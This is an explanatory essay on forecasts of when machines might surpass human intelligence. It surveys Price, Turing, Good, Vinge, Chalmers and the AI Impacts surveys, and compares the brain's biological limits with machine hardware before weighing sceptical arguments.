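# When machine intelligence might surpass human intelligence, and what uncertainty about the date justifies

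## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

The expectation that machines will one day exceed human intelligence is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Those who hold it have put the date anywhere from a few decades to many centuries ahead. In November 2012, Huw Price, then Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge, said it seemed a reasonable prediction that "in this or the next century intelligence will escape from the constraints of biology" (Hui, 2012, *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*, Associated Press). Price was founding the proposed Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with the cosmologist Martin Rees and the software engineer Jaan Tallinn, who had helped found Skype. The centre was to study dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

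"This or the next century" covers 188 years, from late 2012 to the end of 2200. Price was more cautious in the University of Cambridge's announcement, saying that humanity "may well be facing" such a shift and that nobody could predict it with certainty.

### Price's argument

The reasons came two months later in an essay for the *New York Times*. Price (2013), in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, described sharing a taxi with Tallinn, who thought himself as likely to die in an accident involving artificial intelligence as from heart disease or cancer. Price had seen no strong case for quite that much pessimism. He did think that humans were approaching one of the most significant moments in their history, and he rested this on three propositions:

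1. The level and general shape of human intelligence are contingent: they result from biological constraints and accidents.
2. That intelligence is nonetheless essential to what people are, and it accounts for their success as a species.
3. Technology is likely to offer ways around the biological constraints, either by altering human minds or by producing machines with comparable abilities.

The claim of contingency rests on a view of evolution as a process that solves an optimisation problem under tight limits. The brain had to fit through a birth canal and run on little energy, and mutation and selection had to reach it from whatever ancestors were available. This process did not optimise for the greatest possible intelligence, so there is no particular reason to think the human level is a ceiling. It does not follow that much higher intelligence is possible, or that engineers can surpass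 the human level. Price needs the claim about technology to support those conclusions.

He compares human intelligence to Mount Fuji. People have lived on the same peak for hundreds of generations, and its height above the surrounding land lets them dominate their environment. Technology may now reshape that peak or raise higher ones elsewhere. If human success depends on the peak's height, a higher one changes the conditions under which people live, whatever its builders intended.

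Price says the most contested part of the argument is the claim that machines are likely to match or pass human intelligence, and he spends much of the essay answering sceptics. He gives no date, and writes only that he sees no good reason to think it won't happen "in time scales we could reasonably care about".

Price answers the complaint that nobody knows what "intelligence" means with a pragmatic test: "Don't think about what intelligence is, think about what it does." Put crudely, intelligence lets humans control their environment much better than any other species can. We can then ask whether machines might do this even better than humans, without settling whether a machine understands anything or has experiences.

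The test helps avoid a dispute over definitions, but it is a poor measure. Control comes in degrees, and Price names no threshold. Human control has also grown enormously in the last few centuries while the brain, by his own account, has barely changed, so much of that control must come from accumulated knowledge and institutions. A machine that outperformed any single person might still achieve far less than several billion people do together.

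### Turing, Good and Vinge

Price was restating an old idea. Turing (1951) argued for it in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk broadcast on BBC radio on 15 May that year. His argument relied on a property he called universality. A digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any other machine that takes in data and prints out results, because a programmer can make it calculate what the other machine would do. If a brain is a machine of that sort, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain.

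Turing acknowledged that perhaps no calculation could predict a brain's behaviour even in principle, as the physicist Arthur Eddington had argued from quantum mechanics. He also said that the computer would probably have to be at least a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester, unless storage improved, and that nobody knew how to write the program. He thought that by the end of the century a machine could probably answer typed questions so well that people would find it extremely difficult to tell it from a man. He gave a much longer timescale for the danger that machines might supersede humanity, which he called "remote but not astronomically remote". If it came at all, he thought, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium. In another 1951 lecture, which Price (2016) quotes in *We need the best of human intelligence*, Turing thought it probable that machine thinking,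 once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". This is consistent with his estimate of a millennium if that was an outer limit.

I. J. Good, a statistician and former colleague of Turing's, proposed a way that machines could outstrip people. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". (The paper appeared in the series *Advances in Computers*, although the Cambridge announcement says it was in *New Scientist*.) Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile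 enough to tell them how to control it.

Good's argument needs a reason to think that each round of improvement will not be so much harder than the last that the series peters out, and he did not supply one. He did offer a guess about the first step. He thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He also judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which left less than forty years from when he drafted the paper in 1963. He described his conclusions as primarily his own opinions.

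Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, took up Good's runaway process and gave it a popular name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years". He knew that enthusiasts had been promising this for thirty years, and he gave specific dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." His main evidence was the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also allowed for routes other than a thinking computer, including large networks, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. He acknowledged that if single neurons compute far more than most people supposed, hardware might level off long before it matched the brain, and the event might never come.

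Good's century ended without his machine, and Vinge's window stays open until the end of 2030.

### Possible, this century, soon

The claim that machines will surpass human intelligence can mean that it is possible, that it will happen this century, or that it will happen soon. Writers often switch between these meanings. Each implies the ones before it but not the ones after it, so a person can consistently assign a 95% probability to it being possible, 70% to it happening by 2100, and 15% to it happening by 2035.

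Evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for another. Price's propositions bear on possibility, and would be much the same if the event were three hundred years off. Supporting "this century" also requires an estimate of how much work remains and how fast people are doing it, and supporting "soon" requires knowing a good deal about current systems. Objections also differ in which claims they affect. Showing that progress from current methods is slowing would weaken "soon" but not possibility, whereas a proof that brains do something no machine can do would refute all three claims, at least for the abilities it covered.

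The word "surpass" tends to obscure the step from matching human intelligence to exceeding it. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) wrote that humans may create human-level AI this century and that an intelligence explosion may follow shortly after. These are separate forecasts, since one could accept the first and expect machines to stay near the human level for a long time, or expect the explosion but not until the 2200s. In 2016, Price reported that most AI specialists thought machine intelligence was more likely than not within the century, but this referred only to reaching the human level.

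### The milestones

A forecast needs an event that people could recognise, and the literature uses several. Two come from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact wording from the autumn 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents.

| Milestone | What has to be true |
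|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Full automation of labour (FAOL) | For every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work |
| Superintelligence | AI far exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive field |

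Both survey definitions concern feasibility. Respondents were asked to ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines, as well as cases where being human is itself the qualification, such as sitting on a jury. In the 2023 survey, respondents collectively gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116, even though the two look like almost the same event, since an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. A quoted date is therefore of little use unless the reader knows which milestone it refers to. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ so much. They suggest, among other things, that people may think of physical work when they hear "occupation" and forget it when they hear "task".

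AGI is the loosest of the four terms, and each forecaster tends to use it for a different level of ability. In 2012 the University of Cambridge treated it as the modern name for Good's ultraintelligent machine, which is far above the level in the table and much closer to superintelligence. Superintelligence covers two different kinds of mind. Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like a human one that only runs much faster, and "strong superhumanity" for a mind of a better kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at enormous speed might never arrive at a human insight.

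The definitions in the table could be met in a different order, with superintelligence arriving before HLMI. Read literally, HLMI requires a machine that can wire a house more cheaply than an electrician. An AI system could far exceed the best mathematicians and lawyers, and be a superintelligence by the definition above, while electricians still had work that no machine could do at their price.

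### How to read a forecast

In this field, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. At its best, it gives a probability for each year. Let $T$ be the year of arrival and $F(t)$ the probability that $T$ is no later than $t$. The curve $F$ starts near zero and rises. The 10% point, the median and the 90% point are the years in which $F$ reaches 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. If the forecaster thinks the event may never happen, the curve levels off below 1.

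Suppose that two people, Ada and Ben, forecast AGI under the same definition, counting each date from the end of the year:

| | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2030 | 2040 | 2080 |
| Ben | 2036 | 2040 | 2046 |

Both have a median of 2040, meaning that each would take either side of an even bet on AGI arriving by then. Neither predicts that it will arrive in 2040 itself, though a newspaper might well report that. Ada puts 40% on the ten years from 2031 to 2040. If she spreads it evenly, 2040 gets 4%, so she is 96% sure that AGI will not arrive that year.

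The rest of the curve matters at least as much as the median. Ada gives a 10% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2030 and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2080 or never. Ben puts 80% on a single decade. A government that wanted a 90% chance of being ready in time would have to finish preparing by 2030 if it trusted Ada and by 2036 if it trusted Ben. An average date can't replace the median, because if any of Ada's last 10% stands for "never", there is no average date.

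A median also moves later as years pass without AGI. If 2040 ends without AGI and Ada has learned nothing else, half of her original probability is left, of which 40 percentage points lie between 2041 and 2080, or one point a year. Half of the remainder is 25 points, so her median moves from 2040 to 2065, although she has not changed her mind about anything.

By this standard, the early forecasts were incomplete. Good gave a probability for only one date, more than 50% by the end of 2000. Vinge gave a range of dates without a probability. Turing's millennium was an outer limit that applied only if the event happened at all.

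Modern surveys are designed to estimate the whole probability curve. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three points. Half of the respondents were given the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and asked for the years; the other half were given dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for the probabilities. The researchers fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and averaged the curves. For HLMI, the average reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

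An average of this kind is wide both because each respondent is unsure and because the respondents disagree with one another, and it cannot show these two effects separately. A later analysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, therefore adds a band that contains the middle half of the individual curves. The choice of a gamma distribution also affects the result, because its curve always rises to 1 eventually. The fit therefore treats a respondent who thinks HLMI may never come as one who thinks it may come very late.

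## Which limits of the brain would a machine not share?

Price's claim that human intelligence is no natural ceiling rests on the constraints under which brains evolved. Biologists have measured many of them, including how large a brain can grow, how much power it gets, how fast its signals travel, how long it works and how quickly selection can change it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ten advantages that digital minds would have over brains. AI Impacts reprints the passage in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. But some of the biological limits are weaker than popular accounts suggest, and machines have physical limits too.

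### Size and birth

The human brain weighs about 1,350 grams and is roughly three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's. The usual explanation for why it is no larger begins with childbirth. The anthropologist Sherwood Washburn proposed that walking on two legs favoured a compact pelvis while bigger brains needed a wide birth canal, a conflict he called the "obstetrical dilemma". Early birth eased this conflict by letting much of the brain's growth happen outside the womb. Cordey, Webb and Haeusler (2023), in *Take it to the limit*, put a human newborn's brain at 28% of the size of its mother's, compared with an average of 43% in other primates.

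Those figures make it doubtful that the birth canal limits the size of the adult brain. It limits the size of the head at birth, but more than two-thirds of the adult brain grows later. A longer childhood could produce a larger adult brain without a larger newborn head, though parents would have to feed and protect a helpless child for longer.

Biologists also disagree about why human babies are born so immature. A rival hypothesis holds that labour begins when the fetus needs more energy than the mother's metabolism can sustain. The proposed ceiling, about 2.1 times her resting rate before pregnancy, came from a study of 12 British women. Cordey and colleagues pooled 12 studies covering 303 women and found that average energy use exceeded the ceiling in a third of them. Across all the studies, average energy use rose steadily towards birth instead of levelling off. They also calculated that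 a fetus would have to weigh 4.9 kg at 40 weeks to reach the ceiling, far more than most newborns weigh.

The pelvic explanation has held up better, but it now involves more than walking. *The genetic architecture of and evolutionary constraints on the human pelvic form* (2025) used 31,115 body scans from UK Biobank, a British health database. Narrower birth canals were associated with a higher risk of obstructed labour, but also with faster walking, less hip arthritis and fewer disorders of the pelvic floor, the muscles that hold up the abdominal organs. KLI's *Human evolution and the obstetrical dilemma* (2026) describes a hypothesis that the need to support these organs is a key reason the canal has stayed narrow.

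A tight fit at birth is also not unique to humans. Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique*, compared newborn heads with maternal pelvises across about thirty primate species. Humans had the tightest fit of any ape, but in squirrel monkeys the newborn's head is larger than the birth canal. Tight births therefore look like a common primate problem rather than a special consequence of high intelligence. Every explanation in the dispute involves pregnancy or the pelvis, which machines don't have, so the dispute matters little to Price's conclusion.

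### Power

The energy limit is easier to establish. The brain uses about 400 kilocalories a day, or about 20 watts, according to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*. (Price gave "something like 1,000 calories per day" in his 2013 essay, which would be 48 watts.) The brain is 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its energy, and nearer 50% in infants, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025). For most of human history, people had to find the food to supply that energy every day.

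This budget keeps neurons, the cells that carry the brain's signals, firing far below their maximum rate. A neuron could in theory fire 500 times a second, and it would transmit the most information at about 250, but the actual average is about 4. A synapse, the junction between two neurons, passes on only about a fifth of the impulses that reach it. The neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey told Quanta Magazine that evolution had maximised the information sent per unit of energy rather than the total. The most energy-efficient firing rate is below 10 times a second.

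The brain uses only about 5% more energy during effortful, goal-directed thought than at rest. Most of its energy goes to keeping cells ready to fire and running the body.

### Speed and wiring

A neuron's maximum firing rate is somewhat higher than the 200 firings a second that Bostrom gives. In *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex* (2016), Wang, Ke and colleagues applied increasing current to the fastest type of cell in slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from 24 patients. Over half a second, these cells averaged 338 firings a second at their limit, and individual cells ranged from 191 to 641.

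The standard figure for nerve conduction is up to 120 metres per second, but few connections in the brain come near that speed. In a 2026 preprint, *White matter conduction in the human brain is mostly slow*, Romero-Santiago, Yáñez-Ramos and colleagues measured conduction along four large bundles of fibres in 17 patients, whose brains they stimulated through electrodes that doctors had already implanted. They found many slow connections and a few fast ones.

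Limited space helps explain why not all of the brain's long-distance wiring is fast. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* notes that conduction speed in fibres with an insulating sheath rises roughly in proportion to diameter. A signal ten times as fast therefore needs a fibre about ten times as wide, with about a hundred times the cross-section. Long-distance wiring already makes up about half of the human brain, according to *Making BREAD*, so there is no room to widen all of it this much.

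Wiring also makes larger brains disproportionately expensive. Suppose that every neuron had to connect directly to a fixed fraction of all the others. With $N$ neurons, the number of connections grows as $N^2$. Their average length grows with the width of the brain, which is proportional to $V^{1/3}$, where $V$ is its volume. If fibres of constant thickness fill most of the space, then

$$V \propto N^2 V^{1/3}, \quad \text{so} \quad V \propto N^3.$$

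Doubling the number of neurons would multiply the brain's volume by eight and double the distance signals travel. Real brains avoid this growth by keeping most connections local. *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?* concludes that brains probably have to give up some computational power in this way to limit their size and energy use.

Lifespan and the pace of selection also limit the brain. *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain* reports that the brain's wiring often keeps maturing until about age 30, and Bostrom says permanent decay sets in after a few decades of experience. Whatever a person has learned and not passed on is lost at death. Selection acts once a generation, which allows four rounds a century if a generation lasts 25 years.

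### What a machine would gain

The skull limits the size of a human brain, but engineers can expand a machine by adding hardware to its building or putting up another building. Signal speed also limits size. Bostrom calculates that if a signal must travel between any two parts of a system and back within 10 milliseconds, a system using nerve signals, at 120 metres per second, must fit into 0.11 cubic metres. A system using optical signals could fill about $6.1 \times 10^{17}$ cubic metres, the size of a dwarf planet.

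Signal speed constrains a human brain even though the brain is far smaller than 0.11 cubic metres, because the permitted volume is proportional to the cube of the speed. A ball with the volume of a human brain is a little under 14 cm across, so signals must average about 27 metres per second to cross it and return in time.

Fast components matter most for work that must happen in sequence. Bostrom estimates that a brain can perform not much more than a hundred sequential steps in under a second. The brain compensates by running an enormous number of operations at once, but many useful algorithms cannot be split up that way because each step needs the result of the one before.

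A machine's larger memory is a less certain advantage. People can hold only four or five items in mind at once, and by one estimate that Bostrom cites, an adult's long-term memory stores about a billion bits, less than a cheap phone. Writing already makes up for much of this, but it doesn't let people consider fifty facts at once so that a pattern among them becomes obvious. Bostrom raises the possibility that a larger working memory would allow this.

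Software also has advantages with no close counterpart in biology. A programmer can change one part of a system, test it, and restore the old version if the new one is worse. Bostrom also suggests that a machine could have specialised machinery for engineering or programming, much as people have for sight. Seeing feels effortless because people evolved dedicated circuits for it, although it takes far more computation than the geometry problems they find hard.

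The most important difference may be that a machine's knowledge can be copied exactly. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made this the main subject of a public lecture in May 2023, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) outlines. A brain learns by adjusting its own connections, and those adjustments would be useless in another brain. Hinton calls this kind of computation "mortal" because the knowledge dies with the hardware. People can save it only by teaching it to others, who learn slowly by imitating what the teacher says and does.

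A digital neural network stores its knowledge as a list of numbers called weights. Any suitable computer can load the weights and run the same network, so the network can survive the destruction of a machine if someone has backed up the weights. Copies of a network can also learn together. Each copy trains on different data and calculates how its weights should change. The system averages these changes and applies the result to every copy, so they all benefit from data that only one has processed. People who each read a different book cannot combine what they have learned in this way.

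The benefit of sharing what is learned between copies of a digital network is hard to estimate. In a June 2025 talk, summarised in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton said that this method makes digital networks millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information. That comparison describes how much the networks can share, and much of what they share may be redundant. The method also requires copies of the same network. Bostrom similarly says that swapping memories would not work between just any two machines.

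He also expects copies to cooperate better than people do, since a group of identical programs could share one goal. But if each program is built to protect its own hardware, their goals could conflict as much as people's do. Copies would also share every blind spot, so a thousand of them checking one another's work may all miss the same mistake.

### Two ratios that do not measure intelligence

A nerve signal moving at 100 metres per second crosses 10 cm, most of the width of a brain, in 1 millisecond. Light in an optical fibre covers the same distance in about half a nanosecond, two million times faster.

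A machine can also use far more power than a brain, which runs on about 20 watts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that the computers at Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee, can draw about 946 megawatts, enough to run about 47 million brains. By November 2026 a site at New Carlisle had overtaken it, at about 1,037 megawatts.

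The factor of two million compares only how fast signals travel. The time a thought takes depends on its whole chain of steps, and a computer also has to fetch data, do arithmetic and wait for other parts to finish. A neuron may also combine thousands of inputs when it fires, so one firing is not equivalent to one switch of a transistor. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, therefore supposes that a thousand transistor operations might be needed to match one neural event. With transistors switching two billion times a second and neurons firing a hundred times, a factor of 20,000 would remain. But the thousand is only a supposition, and even if it is right, the machine might be no wiser for its speed, like Vinge's accelerated dog.

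Distance can limit a data centre more than a brain, relative to how fast each operates. A two-gigahertz processor completes a clock cycle every half a nanosecond, and light in fibre takes about 5,000 of those cycles to cross a site 500 metres wide. A neuron firing 200 times a second fires every 5 milliseconds, and a nerve signal crosses 10 cm of brain in a fifth of that time. Programmers therefore have to arrange a data centre's work so that distant chips seldom wait for one another.

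The figure of 47 million concerns the power a system consumes, which doesn't measure what it achieves. A two-kilowatt kettle draws as much power as a hundred brains. Having more of the right kind of hardware doesn't guarantee greater intelligence either, since a sperm whale's brain is about five times as large as a person's. Kaj Sotala, who has also catalogued the advantages of digital minds, counts hardware as an advantage only beyond the minimum needed to match a human brain. Nobody knows that minimum, and the estimates he quotes for simulating a brain differ by up to a factor of ten million.

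The figure is rough even as a comparison of power. It describes the site's capacity, and the site may draw less. Epoch AI says such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. A single site may also run many unrelated jobs. Brains need bodies, and if the brain uses a fifth of the body's energy, 946 megawatts would support about 9.5 million resting people. The data centre also needs extra power for cooling.

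### What machines need that brains do not

The power ratio can also count in the brain's favor. A person can hold a conversation, drive home and cook dinner with a brain that runs on 20 watts, and no machine yet does all of that on the same power.

Machines differ from brains partly because exactly the same digital model can run on different computers. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) says that this ability requires a lot of energy and precise manufacture. He considers an alternative, low-power analogue hardware that learns to exploit the quirks of its own components. Such hardware might come closer to the brain's efficiency, but its knowledge could not be copied exactly to another machine and would be lost when the hardware failed, as a brain's is at death.

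Moving information takes far more energy than computing with it, both on chips and in brains. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites about 20 femtojoules for adding two numbers on a chip and 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, roughly 64,000 times as much. In the human cortex, communication takes 35 times as much energy as computation, according to *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (Levy and Calvert, 2021). Faster arithmetic does little for a machine that spends most of its energy moving data.

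Physics also limits machines. No signal can travel faster than light, and erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. The 20 femtojoules for an addition is about 200,000 times the minimum for erasing 32 bits, so engineers have room to improve, though they may not be able to build devices anywhere near that minimum.

Someone who heard 20,000 words a day would have heard about 150 million by the age of 20, while developers train large language models on trillions. This comparison overstates how efficiently the brain learns, since the listener has also had twenty years of seeing, touching and acting, and started with a brain that evolution had already shaped. It also leaves out what the training produces. Hinton says that large chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person, and developers can copy a trained model as often as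 they like. Still, a system that needs so many examples is at a disadvantage where few exist, as in a new branch of science or a rare disease.

People can grow food almost anywhere, but only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. The effect is visible at Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips and has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to an estimate on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. Machines also need a lot of electricity. Each of the two largest sites can draw more power than the city of San Diego, which uses about 800 megawatts on average. These needs limit how fast machines can multiply, despite the theoretical advantages of copying, but they have not stopped the growth so far. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

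### Is the brain already near its best?

Price allowed that biology might have reached "some sort of fundamental maximum" despite its constraints. Some research suggests that evolution has tuned the brain closely. Average firing rates fall in the range that gives the most information per unit of energy. In Levy and Calvert's model, a cortical neuron gets the most computation per joule with about 2,000 working inputs, which is close to the number they derived from anatomical data. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* (2014) reports that a typical synapse in human or macaque cortex consumes about 7,000 glucose molecules a second, and that this figure stays almost constant within each region from birth to adulthood. One would expect this constancy if each region were running at an economical rate.

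These findings concern efficiency when energy is scarce. They count against the idea that a few easy changes would give a much better brain on the same 20 watts, but they do not limit what a system with more power could do. The firing rates suggest that more power would help, since with energy to spare the most informative rate would be about sixty times the actual average. The brain is also far from the physical limit of energy efficiency. Levy and Calvert estimate that, by the simplest physical measure, a neuron's computation uses about a hundred million times the theoretical minimum energy.

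Maximizing information per joule is different from maximizing intelligence. Evolution could easily have favored a brain that used less energy over one that was better at mathematics but needed an extra meal a day. People whose brains are about the same size and use about the same power also differ widely in what they can do, so the typical human brain cannot be at the limit of what even 20 watts allows.

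## Could machines be unable to surpass us at all?

Even if intelligence can exceed the human level, engineers may not be able to build a machine that does. Brains might do something no machine can, or such a machine might be too hard for people ever to build. Price called his two replies to sceptics "the blow to the head" and "the blow from below".

Human intelligence comes mostly from a physical organ that people can study, so anyone who understood how the brain works would know, at least in principle, how to produce intelligence artificially. Price conceded that this understanding might stay out of reach for the foreseeable future.

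According to the "blow from below" argument, sceptics who think AI could get no further than some level, such as that of a fish or an early mammal, need to explain what biology did next that no machine could do. Price had no idea what that might be.

This second reply shifts the burden of proof, which is fair against someone who is certain that machines must stop improving, but it is not evidence that they will continue. It also treats ability as a single scale, whereas machines have not gained abilities in the order that animals did. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but no robot yet moves through a wood as well as a squirrel. A sceptic could therefore argue that machines will always lack some combination of abilities, but would still have to say which.

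Price added that any ability machines lack would have to matter. Even if computers never write philosophy or appreciate the sublime, they might still control the environment more effectively than people do.

### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers set the case out in numbered steps, so that opponents would have to say which one they reject. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that:

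1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. The conclusion is therefore about what people and machines will be able to do. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, meaning people or machines would choose not to continue.

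The first two premises, if true, would be enough for machines to surpass people. The third, Good's intelligence explosion, faces the separate objection of diminishing returns. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) argues that this third premise rests on implausible assumptions about growth. Someone could accept that argument and still expect machines to surpass the best human minds.

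Chalmers supports the first premise with an argument from emulation, meaning close simulation. He argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts obey laws, and that people will eventually be able to simulate those parts closely enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves. The result would be AI. He also argues from evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. Since people have foresight, they should be able to produce such intelligence much faster.

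Chalmers later gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role. In his second paper with the main title *The Singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries, he accepted that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had raised real doubts about it. Intelligence might evolve on only a tiny fraction of planets, but anyone who asks how easily it evolves must live on one where it did. Its appearance on Earth is therefore weak evidence that it is easy to produce.

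In the same reply, Chalmers gave a rough schedule for emulation. He expected people to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He allowed another century for the rest of the relevant structure and a third for the body and its surroundings. This schedule supports the claim that human-level AI is possible much better than the claim that it will arrive this century. His overall estimate in 2010 was more optimistic. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over half, though he would have been surprised to see it before about 2040.

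The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents cannot have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Brain emulation may have the same limitation, because a more accurate copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one. Machine learning is extendible, because engineers can improve the algorithm or train the system for longer. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, so if one of them reached the human level, it would be odd for progress to stop exactly there.

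### Gödel, the body and the Chinese room

The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, argued from mathematical logic that minds are not computers. Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent formal system $F$ that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a machine could list, cannot prove some true sentence $G_F$, which in effect states that $F$ does not prove it. Lucas claimed that a human mathematician can see that $G_F$ is true. A machine that reasons by $F$ cannot prove $G_F$, so Lucas concluded that the mathematician is not that machine.

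The usual reply is that the mathematician has seen something weaker:

$$\text{if } F \text{ is consistent, then } G_F.$$

$F$ can prove that conditional too. To go further than $F$, the mathematician has to know that $F$ is consistent. If $F$ were a complete description of the mathematician's own reasoning, it would be enormously complicated, and nobody could be confident that it contained no contradiction, especially since people do contradict themselves.

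Chalmers has another reply, which works even if Lucas and Penrose are right about brains. Penrose thinks that brains use quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. These would still be physical processes, and engineers might build an artificial mind that used them, though it would not be a conventional computer.

The computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord objected that ordinary computers cannot create systems in a higher class of computing power. Chalmers replied that mice, apes and Einstein might all belong to the same class, in which case a machine could be much more intelligent than Einstein and still belong to that class.

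*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves a similar theorem. Under its definitions, a system that is both accurate and trusted cannot match human reasoning on certain tasks, including checking computer programs and planning. The theorem does not rule out a system that outperforms people but occasionally makes mistakes or gives them no good reason to trust it. It may matter a great deal for safety, but it does not limit how capable machines can become.

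Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI from the 1960s, thought that human skill does not come from following explicit rules. An experienced driver doesn't consult instructions, and much of what the driver knows comes from having a body and using it. This was a strong objection to programs built from handwritten rules. But Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanical system of another kind, such as a network of simple connected units. Modern AI systems are networks that learn from examples. Chalmers says that, to the extent that bodies and culture are necessary, engineers can give a machine a robot body and put it among other intelligent beings. That may be slow and expensive, and machines still lag behind people most clearly in physical skill.

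John Searle objected in 1980 that a computer would not understand anything merely by running the right program. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. People outside think the man understands the language, but he is only manipulating symbols.

Even if Searle is right, the room's answers are still good, because the thought experiment assumes they are. Answers about how to design a drug or win a war would work equally well whether or not anything in the room understood them. Searle's conclusion might therefore decide whether a machine has a mind, but not whether it can outperform people. For this reason, Chalmers defines intelligence by behaviour for the purposes of his argument.

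### Is the task too hard?

A machine could be possible in principle but impossible to build in practice. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved this for machines that learn human-like behaviour from data. They grant that human thought is a form of computation. They also imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect examples of how people behave in different situations and can use any present or future learning method.

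Her target is modest. Let $B_s$ be the set of behaviours a person might show in situation $s$, and $B$ the set of all behaviours. Picking at random from $B$ would give a human-like behaviour with probability $|B_s|/|B|$. Dr. Ingenia needs a reasonable chance of finding an algorithm $A$ that does a little better:

$$\Pr[A(s) \in B_s] \geq \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n).$$

Here $n$ measures the complexity of the situations, and $\epsilon(n)$ may shrink as $n$ grows, but no faster than some power of $1/n$. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that even this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method for solving it stays fast as it grows. They conclude that a system anything like a human mind is astronomically unlikely within the next few decades.

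*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in one such proof. The proof covers learners that must cope with any pattern of data a computer can generate efficiently, including patterns that cryptographers design to be unlearnable. Human behaviour is only one pattern, and a highly structured one. Chess players almost always make legal moves, for example, so a learner can ignore nearly all illegal ones. The same proof would also rule out learning to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection, which machines have done since 2012, and even learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

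Computer scientists often find that problems that are intractable in the worst case can be solved in practice. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a 1992 proof that training a network with only two hidden units and one output can be NP-complete, and so intractable in the worst case. Engineers routinely train networks billions of times larger, because the examples they meet in practice are not the worst ones.

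Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite. Learning works when the method already suits the structure of the data, and he considers it an open question whether anyone will find a method that suits human behaviour in general. Even a sound proof would apply only to machines that learn to act like people, and a machine could surpass people without resembling them.

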